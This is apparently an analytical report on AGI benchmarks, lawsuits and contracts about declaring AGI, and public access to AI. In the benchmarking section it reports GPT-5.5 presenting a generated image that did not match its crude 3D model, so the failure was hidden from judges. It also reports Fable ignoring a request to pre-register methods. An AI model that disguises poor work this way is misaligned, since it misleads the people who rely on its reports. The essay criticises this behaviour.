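The GDPval scores have other weaknesses. OpenAI designed the test, reports its own models' results and has published the 220 tasks, so developers could train on similar ones. The expert graders agreed with each other only 71% of the time. They may also have recognised some of the models, since Claude often wrote in the first person and Grok occasionally called itself Grok. GPT-5.5's score of 84.9% does not mean that it could do that share of the experts' work.

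The Remote Labor Index is harder to score well on by accident, but it can understate ability if the harness is poor. The Center for AI Safety's 2026 update to the index, *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, gave models a full desktop computer with more than 30 professional programs and up to 24 hours per project. A second agent criticised each piece of work as a demanding client would, and the first agent revised it. With this setup, Claude Fable 5 reached 15.8%, the highest published score, and Claude Opus 4.8 reached 8.3%. Some of the improvement since 2025 therefore comes from the harness rather than the models.

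Human judges also turned out to be necessary. When the Center for AI Safety had an AI agent grade the work instead, the agent gave GPT-5.5 a score of 17.9%, almost three times what human judges gave it. In one project, GPT-5.5 had to design a bathroom and deliver a 3D model and realistic pictures of it. The 3D model was crude and misshapen, but GPT-5.5 used an image generator to make an attractive picture that didn't match the model, and a judge would have to open the 3D file to notice the difference.

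GDPval's weak point is that it gives the model everything it needs, and newer tests have begun to address this. In November 2026, the research firm SemiAnalysis released GDPx, which has tasks in 11 fields and a default time limit of eight hours. Under30CEO's *AI Benchmarks Reality Check* describes a task in which the model must search about 2,000 files for the facts of a company takeover. The best model completed 12% of the tasks, and nearly all the models scored zero in finance and law. Safety filters lowered some models' scores in other fields by blocking work on biology and computer security. OpenAI has also built a second version of GDPval with longer assignments, but IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports only that GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor by 6.2 points.

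A stronger model does not always do better office work. Artificial Analysis (2026), a company that compares AI models, found that GPT-6 Astra did slightly worse than the older GPT-5.6 Sol on the company's own version of GDPval. Astra took 24 turns per task and Sol took 45, so Astra may have stopped too early.

### Research work inside AI companies

AI companies now publish how often their models succeed at their employees' work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October 2026, agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the figure rose from 13% to 35%. The agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring the training of a new model, but only 25% of the time at writing code for the systems that run finished models. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half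 of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) adds that work that looks complete can contain mistakes that take a person substantial effort to correct.

In November 2026, technology writer Ramez Naam's *The Real World vs the Graphs* compared these figures and similar ones from Google with what benchmarks would predict. Naam estimated that agents could succeed 80% of the time on tasks of up to about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure is higher than the company's own because he adjusted for ambiguous or impossible tasks and faulty tools.

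The benchmark estimates, roughly six and nine hours, were 41 times as long as Google's figure and 33 times as long as OpenAI's. METR, whose time horizons are the basis for these estimates, had not measured the newest models at such lengths. The estimates instead convert a model's score on Epoch's capability index into a time horizon, which doubles with each additional five points. An error of five points would therefore double or halve the estimate.

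The two kinds of figures are also based on different measures of human time. METR uses the time a generally skilled programmer needs, and an expert who already knows the problem could be up to ten times faster. This could explain most of the gap, leaving a three- or fourfold difference. Naam takes account of this and still thinks the benchmarks are badly misleading. He is probably right that they overstate what agents can do unsupervised, but "33 times" exaggerates the disagreement.

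Using an 80% success rate also makes the agents look worse than a 50% rate would. They completed 46% of tasks that take two to four hours, so the length at which they succeed half the time is probably around two hours, compared with 16 minutes at the 80% rate. Their success falls slowly as tasks get longer, from 46% to 35% when the length doubles, and they also fail many short tasks. The Center for AI Safety found a similar pattern in freelance work, where success did not fall as projects got longer. Agents could finish some coding and digital art projects in minutes that would take a person hours, but they couldn't transcribe music or test a fast-moving video game, which a professional does quickly.

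For mixed work, the kind of task seems to matter more than its length. An employer can't assume that an agent that completed a six-hour task will also complete a ten-minute one. These figures have their own weakness, because researchers choose which tasks to give the agents and may choose harder ones as the agents improve.

### Running a business

GDPval and the Remote Labor Index test AI on separate pieces of work. In 2023, Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind, proposed testing something closer to a whole job. An AI would get $100,000 and a few months to turn it into $1 million on an online retail platform. It would have to find out what people want to buy, design a product, negotiate with a manufacturer, write the listing and change the marketing when customers complained. People would help only with formalities such as opening a bank account. Suleyman called a system that could do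 this "artificial capable intelligence", and saw it as a stage between the AI of the time and AGI.

Suleyman's test has the advantage that nobody breaks the work into steps for the machine. But it is a poor test of human-level ability, because most people would fail it too. Luck also matters a lot. Someone who knew nothing about business could bet the whole $100,000 at fair odds and have a one in ten chance of ending up with $1 million. Suleyman requires the money to come from retail, which rules out betting, but a single success could still come from a lucky product, so a convincing test would need many attempts. The result would also depend on competition. If thousands of people ran the same model with the same instructions, very few could make a $900,000 profit, however capable the model was.

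In November 2026, Ethan Mollick, who teaches entrepreneurship at the Wharton School, gave Claude Fable 5.2 a more modest task. He reports in his newsletter, One Useful Thing, that he told it to start a business that would earn him at least $20,000 a year for no more than 20 minutes of his time a month. Fable considered 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment salespeople which parks and water projects local governments were planning. It read public agendas from 201 city and county governments to produce the service's first issues, wrote a marketing plan and set prices. It then asked whether it could start sending official requests for public records.

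At that point, Mollick asked only for a demonstration, because he worried that the business would take people's money without giving them anything good. He would have been impressed if a team of his MBA students had produced the plan, and he thought he could make a real attempt at the business with a few hours of human work a week. Fable's own estimate of its chance of success was 20% to 40%. The trial shows that Fable could plan a plausible business, but nobody knows whether it could have found a customer. Suleyman's test is mainly about what happens after the planning.

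Fable showed the same mixture of skill and poor judgement in Mollick's other trials. It turned a small keyboard into a games console at the first attempt, apparently without any published instructions. It also wrote a research paper about what happens when governments change the fee for registering a company. On a first reading, the paper was better than Mollick expects from second-year doctoral students, but it was 182 pages long because Fable answered every criticism by adding an analysis and never cut anything. Fable also didn't register its methods before looking at the results, although Mollick had asked it to.

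When Mollick asked for an enjoyable online version of a famously hard literature course, Fable produced something accurate but dull, then something childish. It didn't notice any of the problems itself, though it could fix each one within minutes once he pointed it out. 凤凰网's *沃顿教授一句“打磨”，Claude反手给自己写了8.7万词规章* (2026), a Chinese news article, describes a trial in which Fable led a group of agents that built 328 virtual worlds in two days. When Mollick told it to stop and improve the ones it had, it wrote its agents an 87,000-word rulebook.

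For these trials, Mollick defined AGI as an AI that matches most human experts at most of the intellectual work people can do on a computer. He judged that Fable "almost" met this definition and called it "Jagged AGI", because it was still well behind people in important parts of many tasks. His definition leaves out physical work and dealing with other people, which he says excludes most actual jobs. The evidence is also only his own judgement of tasks he chose, and no human had fully checked the research paper. Downes (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, found the demonstration convincing but could not afford to use Fable long enough to test it himself.

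"Jagged AGI" is a reasonable description of Fable, but it makes the word AGI less informative. If a system can be AGI and still have gaps that stop it from doing most jobs, an employer can't tell from the label whether to hire a person.

### What failure at jobs shows

A system can fail at a job because it can't attempt the work, as when a chess program is asked to design a bathroom, because it does the work badly, or because it lacks a tool the work requires. Only the first kind of failure is clear evidence against generality.

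Most of the failures in Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index* (RLI) were attempts that went wrong. The RLI reports that 45.6% of the failed projects its reviewers analysed were of poor quality and 35.7% were incomplete. Another 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% had inconsistencies, such as a house whose design changed from one picture to the next. Some projects had more than one fault. This looks much more like low performance than narrowness.

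Missing tools and poor instructions explain some failures. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs had stray black squares until Patwardhan and colleagues told it to check its work and look at its own pages as images. The squares then disappeared, so GPT-5 could already avoid them, and experts preferred its work 5 percentage points more often. But better tools don't prevent every failure. Claude Fable 5 still failed 84% of freelance projects with a full desktop, a day to work and another agent checking the results.

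Failure to learn on the job, however, does count against generality under some definitions, such as Goertzel and Wang's, which depends on learning from experience. A system that plays a game 30 times without improving lacks some of that ability, and a better card editor or a faster computer won't help. But the same system is general under Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's definition because it can read the rules and play.

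Low performance is enough to explain most of the failure of early 2024 systems. The closest GDPval result is for GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in May 2024. BusinessGhana's *OpenAI says GPT-5 stacks up to humans* gives its score as 13.7%, so its work was worse than the professional's on about six tasks in seven, even with all the information in the prompt. There seems to be no Remote Labor Index score for GPT-4, but Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much stronger model from 2025, scored only 0.8%, so GPT-4 would very probably have completed none of the projects. GPT-4 also couldn't reliably operate a computer, which most office jobs require.

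Because these models failed at most jobs, they were not AGI under any definition that requires a system to do most jobs, such as OpenAI's or Nilsson's. They could still be general in Agüera y Arcas and Norvig's sense of being able to attempt almost any task in words. The older definitions, which are based on learning, are also hard for them to meet, since even models released two years later showed little sign of learning from practice.

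### Why many tasks don't add up to a worker

A system that does most of the tasks in a job well may still be unable to do the job. Suppose a job consists of 20 tasks a week and an agent does each one properly 95% of the time. If its mistakes are independent, it gets through a week without one only 36% of the time, because 0.95²⁰ is about 0.36. If it also notices and corrects four out of five of its mistakes, it gets through 82% of weeks without an uncorrected mistake. People make mistakes too, but a good employee catches most of them or knows when to ask for help. The fake picture of a bathroom is worrying because it hid a failure that an honest employee would have reported.

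Someone also has to decide what the tasks are. A manager might ask for a sales forecast when it would be more useful to point out that the sales figures are wrong. GDPval can't test this because its tasks are already fully specified, and the Remote Labor Index starts from a brief that a client has already written. Hong and colleagues tried to include more of this work by giving models tasks that Epoch's own staff do regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra earned 65% of the available marks on average. That is impressive, but a research plan missing a third of what it needs may take a person almost as long to fix as to write.

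Success at separate tasks still matters. Patwardhan and colleagues calculated that experts could save time and money by trying a model first and doing the task themselves if the result wasn't good enough. An employer might then need four people where it used to need five, even if the model couldn't replace any one of them. Similarly, Mollick estimated that his imagined business would need a few hours of human work a week. Fable could do most of the work, but the business would fail without the person.

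In early 2024 the models were good at far fewer of the separate tasks that make up a job. GPT-4 could draft a letter or a short program that a professional would use, and people found this valuable, but it did most professional tasks worse than a professional. It therefore failed at whole jobs partly because it wasn't good enough at the separate tasks.

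## Who can declare that AGI exists, and what depends on it?

On 29 February 2024, Elon Musk asked a California court to declare that GPT-4 was AGI. He had co-founded OpenAI in 2015 and was suing the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and its president Greg Brockman. Agüera y Arcas and Norvig had called language models AGI because they thought the description was right, but Musk wanted the label for its effect on a contract. He argued that Microsoft had no right to GPT-4 if it was AGI.

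### Musk's argument

Musk (2024) says in *Complaint* that he, Altman and Brockman made a "Founding Agreement" that OpenAI would be a non-profit developing AGI for the benefit of humanity, and would keep its technology open unless safety required otherwise. No single signed document contained these terms. Musk pieced them together from emails and from OpenAI's certificate of incorporation, in which OpenAI promises to open-source technology "for the public benefit when applicable". In one email Altman proposed that a foundation should own the technology and use it "for the good of the world", and Musk replied, "Agree on all."

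In September 2020, OpenAI gave Microsoft an exclusive licence to GPT-3. According to Musk, the licence covered only technology that fell short of AGI, and the board of OpenAI's non-profit would decide when OpenAI had reached AGI. He argued that GPT-4 was AGI and therefore outside the licence, and that OpenAI had broken the Founding Agreement by giving it to Microsoft.

Musk's evidence that GPT-4 was AGI was thin. He cited its exam results, including the supposed 90th percentile on the bar exam and 77% on a test for sommeliers, and concluded that it reasoned better than the average person. He also quoted Bubeck's team at Microsoft, who had claimed only that GPT-4 was an incomplete AGI. The Decoder pointed out that GPT-4 did poorly on the GAIA benchmark. Musk made the allegation "on information and belief", a legal phrase for what a plaintiff believes but can't confirm first-hand.

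He used an easy definition of AGI, a machine with intelligence "for a wide variety of tasks like a human". This is close to what Agüera y Arcas and Norvig meant, and GPT-4 arguably met it. He also claimed that GPT-4 was superior to humans at "a wide variety of economically valuable tasks". OpenAI's charter has similar wording, but it requires a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most such work, not just a wide variety of it.

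The licence left OpenAI's board to decide whether the company had reached AGI, so Musk had to explain why a court should decide instead. The board had dismissed Altman in November 2023, but within days he was back and most of the directors had resigned. Musk alleged that Altman and Microsoft had picked their replacements. He said the new directors lacked expertise in AI and had every reason never to find that OpenAI had reached AGI, because Microsoft would then lose its rights. This was a reasonable worry about who was judging. It was grounds for distrusting the board if it said GPT-4 was not AGI, but it was not evidence that GPT-4 was AGI.

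Musk also objected that OpenAI kept GPT-4's design secret and put the model behind a "paywall" by charging for each token. This complaint didn't depend on whether GPT-4 was AGI, because the promise of openness, as he described it, covered all of OpenAI's technology. A ruling that GPT-4 was AGI would have taken the model away from Microsoft, but it wouldn't have opened it to the public. Musk asked for a separate order requiring OpenAI to make its research and technology available.

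### OpenAI's answer and the trial

OpenAI replied to the AGI allegation the next day in a memo to its staff. Axios' *Memos* (2024) quotes Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who wrote that GPT-4 could do small tasks in many jobs but that people still did vastly more of the economy's work. He added that an AGI would be highly autonomous and able to "devise novel solutions to longstanding challenges", and that GPT-4 couldn't do that.

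Kwon's first point is weak because it measures how much people had used GPT-4 rather than what it could do. Even a very capable system would do little of the world's work in its first year. He was right that GPT-4 wasn't autonomous. But solving longstanding problems is a demanding requirement that isn't in OpenAI's charter, and most people never do it at work. AI has since come closer to meeting that requirement than to meeting the charter's. Claude arguably met it in November 2026 by helping to prove the Riemann hypothesis, although a mathematician directed the work.

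In court, OpenAI's lawyers largely avoided the subject. According to South China Morning Post's *ChatGPT creator OpenAI slams Elon Musk’s claims as ‘incoherent’*, they said that OpenAI had no founding agreement, "or any agreement at all with Musk". *Sam Altman’s OpenAI comes out swinging against ‘incoherent’ and ‘frivolous’ Elon Musk* (Hetzner, 2024) reports that they accused him of having supported a for-profit OpenAI as long as he controlled it. They also feared that he would use the case to obtain confidential information for xAI, his own AI company. If Musk had no agreement with OpenAI, the court could dismiss his contract claim without deciding whether GPT-4 was AGI.

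SiliconANGLE (2024) reported that Musk withdrew the suit after a few months without giving a reason and filed a similar one in federal court on 5 August 2024. The new suit kept the AGI allegation as a fallback. In the passage reproduced in HackerNoon's *Musk Challenges Legality of OpenAI's Microsoft Deal*, Musk asked the court to declare Microsoft's licence void or, if it found the licence valid, to rule that GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were AGI and therefore not covered by it.

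The case went to trial in Oakland in spring 2026, and by then it was mainly about whether Altman and Brockman had wrongly turned a charity into a business. If Musk had won, the court could have made OpenAI and Microsoft pay up to $150 billion to OpenAI's non-profit foundation, according to Ruwitch (2026). Musk also wanted Altman and Brockman removed.

On 18 May, after three weeks of testimony and less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. He had three years to sue for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, as The Free Press Journal's *'The Judge & Jury Never Actually Ruled On The Merits'* explains. Since he filed in August 2024, the harm behind the charitable trust claim had to date from August 2021 or later. Musk said that he did not understand until 2023 how far OpenAI had changed, but the jury decided that any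 harm came before the cutoff dates. The verdict was advisory, so the judge, Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, could have rejected it. She accepted it at once and said that there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it, Fortune (2026) reported.

Musk is right that neither the judge nor the jury ruled on the merits. He said he would appeal, but there is no sign of a decision. International Business Times' *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026) describes an appeal in a separate case, in which xAI accused OpenAI of stealing trade secrets. No court appears to have ruled on whether GPT-4 was AGI.

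### The clause between OpenAI and Microsoft

The contract term behind Musk's argument was real, and it changed several times. Willison (2026) collected the public statements about it in *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*. When Microsoft first invested, in July 2019, OpenAI said that it needed a lot of money for computing power and would raise some of it by licensing "some of our pre-AGI technologies". Microsoft would get commercial rights to everything up to AGI and lose them once OpenAI achieved it. This let OpenAI take Microsoft's money without promising it the technology that OpenAI expected to matter most.

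This arrangement needs a way to tell when AGI exists, but the definition in OpenAI's charter isn't precise enough for a contract. Two companies with billions of dollars at stake could argue for years about which work counts as economically valuable, what share of it is "most", and which people the system has to outperform.

In December 2024, The Information reported that OpenAI and Microsoft had agreed on a more concrete definition of AGI the year before. OpenAI would reach AGI only when it had systems that could generate the maximum total profits its earliest investors, including Microsoft, were entitled to. The documents put these profits at about $100 billion.

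This threshold is a strange way to describe intelligence. A narrow system that discovered very profitable drugs could reach it, while a system that did every office job well might not if competition kept its price low. The published summary also mentions no time limit. A business that makes $5 billion a year earns $100 billion in twenty years, so whether a system qualifies would depend heavily on how many years of future earnings count.

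The threshold makes more sense as protection for investors. OpenAI had capped how much its early backers could earn, and under this definition they couldn't lose their rights before OpenAI could pay them up to the cap. If the definition applied to the licence Musk was attacking, it would also have made his evidence irrelevant. A court would have needed to know how much money GPT-4 could make, and its exam results were weak evidence of that.

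In October 2025, OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent panel of experts would have to verify any declaration of AGI by OpenAI (Microsoft, 2025). This met part of Musk's objection, since OpenAI's board would no longer be the only judge. The companies also made less depend on the declaration. Microsoft kept its rights to OpenAI's models and products until 2032, including models developed after AGI. It could also pursue AGI by itself or with other partners, which the earlier deal had forbidden, according to TechRepublic's *Microsoft, OpenAI Rewrite Partnership Rules Amid AGI Power Rebalance*.

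Some large sums still depended on the panel. In February 2026 the companies said that the definition and the process were unchanged, but on 27 April they announced new terms that left little depending on the panel.

| | October 2025 | 27 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's rights to models and products | until 2032, exclusive until AGI | until 2032, not exclusive |
| Sale of OpenAI's models through an API | only on Microsoft's cloud until AGI, with an exception for US national security customers | on any company's cloud |
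| OpenAI's payments to Microsoft from its revenue | until the panel verifies AGI | until 2030, up to a fixed total, "independent of OpenAI's technology progress" |

In *Microsoft, OpenAI Amend Their Agreement Again*, Foley (2026) adds that OpenAI's products will still normally appear first on Microsoft's cloud. Willison concluded from the phrase about technology progress that the AGI clause was dead, and The Verge agreed. They are probably right about nearly all of the clause. But the October deal also let Microsoft use OpenAI's confidential research methods until 2030 or until the panel verified AGI, whichever came first. The new terms that Willison quotes don't cover these methods, so a small part of the clause may survive in the contract, which isn't public.

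Under the October deal, a verified declaration would have helped OpenAI at Microsoft's expense, because OpenAI could have stopped paying Microsoft and sold its models through other clouds. In April the two companies tied most of these terms to dates instead. Both companies know better than almost anyone what frontier models can do, and they evidently preferred not to depend on a judgement about whether a model was AGI.

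### Jensen Huang and Greg Brockman

The best-known declarations of 2026 came from people who didn't need a panel's approval. In March, Jensen Huang, chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, told the podcaster Lex Fridman, "I think we've achieved AGI." According to Gulf News' *‘I think we’ve achieved AGI’*, Fridman had suggested counting an AI as AGI if it could start and run a company worth more than $1 billion. Huang accepted the test but loosened it: "You said a billion, and you didn't say forever." He imagined an AI agent making an app that becomes hugely popular for a short time and then disappears.

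Huang thought that an AI could do this, but he did not claim that any had. As with Suleyman's $1 million challenge, one lucky product could be enough to pass the test, and passing by luck is even easier if the company doesn't have to last. A valuation also depends on what investors believe, so enthusiasm about AI could itself help an AI-run company reach $1 billion.

Huang also conceded in the same conversation that "the odds of 100,000 of those agents building Nvidia is 0%," R&D World reports. No single person could have built Nvidia, but a large group of people did. If 100,000 copies of an AI have no chance of doing what a similar number of people could do, the AI lacks something very important for work. Huang's claim may be true under Fridman's test, but it is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's charter or Nilsson's employment test.

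On 7 September, a few days after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Huang wrote on social media that "AGI has arrived". In March, before Astra was available, he had already said that AGI existed. He didn't say whether he considered Astra a second example of AGI or was now using a stricter standard.

Brockman had been more careful than Huang in the spring. He said he was "70 to 80% there" and expected AGI within a couple of years. By his rough standard, an AGI would still be uneven in its abilities but could do almost any intellectual task that a person does on a computer.

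At Astra's launch he told journalists that it was reasonable to feel that the AGI era had begun. He said people might look back in a couple of years and decide that AGI arrived around the time of the launch, perhaps with Astra itself. Information Age's *OpenAI says 'the AGI era' is here. Experts disagree* (2026) reports that he considered Astra's ability to control a user's computer especially important, because it could work through spreadsheets, forms and web pages, often at superhuman speed. He went further in an interview, saying, "For me personally, I do think we're there."

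These are opinions, and Brockman presented them that way. OpenAI did not publish a formal finding that Astra met its charter. At about the same time, Altman called AGI "a very poorly defined" term and an "irrelevant marketing term". By Brockman's standard from the spring, Astra's results were mixed. OpenAI reported that Astra completed 72.6% of the tasks in OSWorld 2.0, a test of computer use. A system that fails more than a quarter of such tasks can't yet do nearly all of them, unless most people would fail those tasks too. OpenAI later reported that agents completed fewer than half of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, which also suggests that Brockman was premature.

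### The AGI Society's comparison

A week after the launch, the AGI Society, a research organisation with its own journal, compared Astra with the tests researchers have proposed for general intelligence. It observed that neither Huang nor Brockman had named a definition, test or threshold in September. But it acknowledged that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI, so they had not ignored an official standard.

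The evidence for Astra was strong in some areas and missing in others. Besides the ARC-AGI-3 scores, the Society could cite OpenAI's own results for programming, science, computer security and office work. But for the Turing and Lovelace tests, it had evidence only from earlier GPT models. A machine passes the Lovelace test if it creates something its designers can't explain from how they designed it.

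Other proposed tests require a machine with a body. In the coffee test, suggested by Apple's co-founder Steve Wozniak, a machine must enter an unfamiliar house and make coffee. The Society also looked at benchmarks for Atari games, robots and self-driving cars. Because some results are missing, nobody has shown Astra to be as general as some of these researchers required, but a model with no result on a test hasn't failed it. Some of the tests would be expensive to run, and someone who leaves physical work out of AGI can ignore several.

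The Society also raised the problem of what counts as one system. Within days of the declarations, OpenAI announced a proposed solution to a famous problem about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. An unreleased, more capable model had produced the proof, and Astra had only helped put it into a form that a computer could check, so the result supported Brockman less than it first seemed to. If one model proves theorems, another drives a car and a third makes videos, their developers may have covered a wide range of tasks without any one model being general. But a user who reaches several models through one product may not care which one did a task.

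One test on the Society's list has a clear pass mark. Marcus and Miles Brundage, a former OpenAI researcher, proposed ten very different tasks and agreed that a system that could do eight of them would be strong evidence of generality. Marcus referred to these tasks in his September reply to Huang. Results on them could prove Marcus wrong, whereas no result could have shown that Huang's claim that "AGI has arrived" was false.

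### What the sceptics say

Toby Walsh, an AI researcher at the University of New South Wales, told Information Age that he would be amazed if Astra had matched all human cognitive abilities. He was confident that people could find trivial things that an eight-year-old can do and Astra can't. He is very likely right, given how uneven these models' abilities are. But "all" is a stricter standard than most definitions use. Chen and colleagues require almost all cognitive tasks, and Morris and colleagues require most of them, so a few such failures wouldn't rule out AGI under either definition. They would matter more if they came from a general weakness, such as not learning from practice. Walsh also thinks that ARC-AGI-3 measures only one part of intelligence, the ability to adapt efficiently to something new, and that there will probably never be a single test for AGI.

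Rebecca Johnson, who studies AI evaluation at the University of Sydney, objects to the definitions themselves and calls AGI "a philosophy-of-science problem masquerading as a benchmark problem". She says the definition in OpenAI's charter depends on what counts as economically valuable, which varies with wages, laws and what a society chooses to reward, and that it gives no weight to things like care or ethical judgement. OpenAI has elsewhere described AGI as AI that is "generally smarter than humans", and Johnson asks which humans, at what, and with which tools.

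Her questions are good, but they don't quite support her conclusion. She doesn't believe Astra is AGI, because nobody has a definition stable enough to judge it by. If that is right, nobody can judge that Astra isn't AGI either. Her reason also seems too pessimistic, because people can pick a definition and check whether a system meets it, even though they can't agree on one. GPT-4 fairly clearly failed to meet most of the demanding definitions.

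Marcus's fuller objections date from a lecture in October 2025. He called language models "deeply flawed imitators", citing one that couldn't label the parts of an elephant and another that drew five hands when asked for three. These examples are limited evidence against Astra, which was released eleven months later. He also argued that the gains from making models bigger were already fading, but Epoch's index rose 17 points between GPT-5 and Astra. His argument that models fail on tasks unlike their training data, and that more data and computing power won't fix this, is harder to dismiss, although Astra's performance on ARC-AGI-3 is evidence against a strong version of it.

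### What each of them had to gain

Nearly everyone who has made a prominent claim about whether AGI exists had something riding on the answer.

| Who | What they said | What they stood to gain or lose |
|---|---|---|
| Musk, 2024 | GPT-4 is AGI | would weaken a competitor of xAI and might open OpenAI's research to it |
| OpenAI, 2024 | GPT-4 is not AGI | kept its licence deal with Microsoft, its largest backer |
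| Huang, 2026 | AGI exists | more demand for Nvidia's chips |
| Brockman, 2026 | AGI is probably here | publicity for a new model, and a stronger case to investors |
| Marcus, 2025 and 2026 | language models are not AGI | his reputation, after more than two decades of criticising the approach |

Huang has the largest financial stake. In March he projected at least $1 trillion in revenue from two generations of Nvidia's chips through 2027, and companies buy those chips largely because they expect AI to become more capable. Brockman's company was expected to go public, and Musk's defeat in May had removed one obstacle. Musk promised to give any damages to charity, but he could have gained more than damages.

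When Brockman said in September that AGI had arrived, OpenAI's payments to Microsoft no longer depended on AGI, so as far as the public terms show, he gained nothing under the contract by saying it. If he had said it in March, people could have suspected him of preparing to stop those payments.

OpenAI's denial in 2024 shows that having a motive to make a claim doesn't settle whether it is true. The company had a strong interest in saying that GPT-4 was not AGI, and by the definition in its own charter it was right. We could check this without trusting Kwon, because GPT-4 was available and the charter was public. Huang's and Brockman's statements of September 2026 are harder to check because neither man said what would show he was wrong, so their interests matter more.

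## What would make AGI generally accessible?

In June 2026, OpenAI listed "Give everyone on Earth a personal AGI" as one of its three main goals. Altman and Pachocki (2026) add in *Built for broad benefit* that people should be able to use AI as much as they need. They don't give a price or say whether everyone would get the same model that OpenAI's researchers use.

Claims about the past are just as vague. If someone thinks that GPT-4 was AGI and that the public had access to it in early 2024, they could mean that a curious person could try it once, or that a firm in any country could run its own copy. The following questions turn the phrase into something we can check:

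- Who may use the system: anyone, or only people whom the developer or a government has approved?
- What does it cost?
- In which countries can people use it?
- How much can one person use it in a day?
- Which uses do the safeguards block?
- Do users get the same model as the developer's own staff, or an older or weaker one?
- Can outsiders inspect how it works?
- Can anyone modify it and run it on their own hardware?

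Meeting one condition for access may not be enough if another is unmet. For example, people can't use a free model if the developer blocks it in their country, or a downloadable model if their computer can't run it.

### Access and benefit

In its charter, OpenAI commits to using its influence over AGI to ensure that it is "used for the benefit of all", but does not promise anyone access to it. A company could keep that commitment without letting the public use the system, for example by using it privately to develop a malaria vaccine and then giving the vaccine away. OpenAI also writes in the charter that it expects safety and security concerns to lead it to publish less of its research.

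People can also have access to AI without benefiting from it. A translator can buy the same subscription as her clients and still lose her livelihood because they no longer need her. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* lists how to govern AI systems, how to distribute their benefits and how to share access as three separate questions.

OpenAI has since come closer to promising access. In *Our principles*, Altman (2026) says the company's goal is to put "truly general AI in the hands of as many people as ...". But he also expects there may be periods when OpenAI has to "trade off some empowerment for more resilience", which means limiting what people can do with AI to protect society. So even this newer goal is conditional, and OpenAI would decide when to impose those limits.

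### Four meanings of "democratising AI"

AI companies often describe wider access as "democratising" AI. *Democratising AI* (Seger, Ovadya and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes four meanings of the term.

| What spreads | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Use | more people can use AI | a free chatbot |
| Development | more people can help to design and build AI | BLOOM, a language model that over 1,000 volunteers developed and that works in 46 languages |
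| Profits | more people share the money that AI companies make | the Windfall Clause, a proposed pledge by AI firms to donate part of any enormous profits, such as those above 1% of the world's economic output |
| Governance | the people whom AI affects have a say in decisions about it | a randomly chosen group of citizens who deliberate and recommend rules |

These aims can conflict. Software for discovering drugs is useful mainly to pharmaceutical researchers, but other people could use it to find new poisons. If the public voted to restrict such software, the vote would democratise governance but reduce access for use and development. Publishing a model's weights lets far more people build on the model but makes any later vote to restrict it very hard to enforce. Widening use can also conflict with sharing profits, because a company that gives its model away has less money to share.

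Seger and her co-authors also warn against taking a developer's announced restrictions at face value. In February 2023, Meta released the weights of its first LLaMA model only to academics and others it approved case by case. A week later the weights leaked, and anyone could download them. Google researchers withheld the code for a method of copying an artistic style because they feared misuse, and one person reproduced the method in 11 days. Who can use a system therefore depends on what people can do in practice as well as what the developer permits.

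Seger and colleagues conclude that governance should come first. In their view, the value of wider use depends on the interests and values of the people it affects, so wider use is not good in itself. They recommend the phrase "broad accessibility" when the speaker only means that more people can use AI. In *What Do We Mean When We Talk About "AI Democratization"?*, Seger (2024) likewise argues against treating "democratization" as a synonym for publishing a model's weights.

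The objection to the word "democratising" is right, because it implies that the public made what is really a company's pricing decision. The case for prioritising governance is convincing for uses that endanger other people, such as making poisons, but less convincing for uses that mainly affect the user. If most people would rather nobody took medical advice from a chatbot, it isn't obvious that they should decide this for someone who can't reach a doctor.

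It is also unclear who should vote on a model that people use in well over a hundred countries. Existing democratic institutions stop at national borders, as Seger and her co-authors acknowledge. They suggest putting such questions to a random sample of people, perhaps drawn from the whole world, and report that Meta has tried something similar on nearly that scale for its own policy questions. A company would give up much more control by letting such a group decide who gets its best model.

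### Structured access

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) describes an option that discussions of access often overlook, between publishing a model and keeping it secret. The developer lets people use the model without giving them a file they could copy. Users send requests to the developer's servers and get back answers. Shevlane compares this to a keycard that opens some of the rooms in a building.

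The arrangement needs two sets of controls. Use controls determine who can use the system and for what. A developer can impose them by training the model to refuse certain requests, or by vetting users, monitoring for misuse and limiting how many requests each person can make. Modification and reproduction controls stop users from getting around the use controls, since someone who has the weights can retrain the model until it no longer refuses anything.

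OpenAI's GPT-3 was an early example. The company considered some uses safe, such as extracting keywords from a passage. It banned others, such as spam, and judged others case by case, such as writing social media posts. It didn't want other firms to build open-ended chatbots on GPT-3, but it would probably have accepted one that only discussed mathematics. A firm could build such a chatbot by starting every prompt with a few sample exchanges, including one in which the chatbot declines to answer a question about politics. OpenAI could see the prompts, so it could in theory notice if the firm later dropped the restriction.

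Shevlane argues that publishing some parts of a model and withholding others gives a developer less control than running the model on its own servers. Researchers at Microsoft tried partial publication with a chatbot called DialoGPT, whose replies were sometimes offensive. They released the model without the last piece of code needed to produce text. The chatbot was unusable without that code, but anyone who found a substitute online could use it for everything. A developer also can't take back what it has published, and the people who receive it can pass it on. If the developer runs the model itself, it can close an account or withdraw an ability that turns out to be dangerous.

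One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane has two replies. First, he argues that publishing a model lets each user do what they like with it but gives them no power over what others do with it. People get that power only if they can help set the rules, and governments or independent bodies could set rules for structured access. Second, he argues that spreading a technology doesn't necessarily help the weak. When handcuffs became widely available, the police kept the power to arrest people. Likewise, an employee can't simply start using AI surveillance software on the boss.

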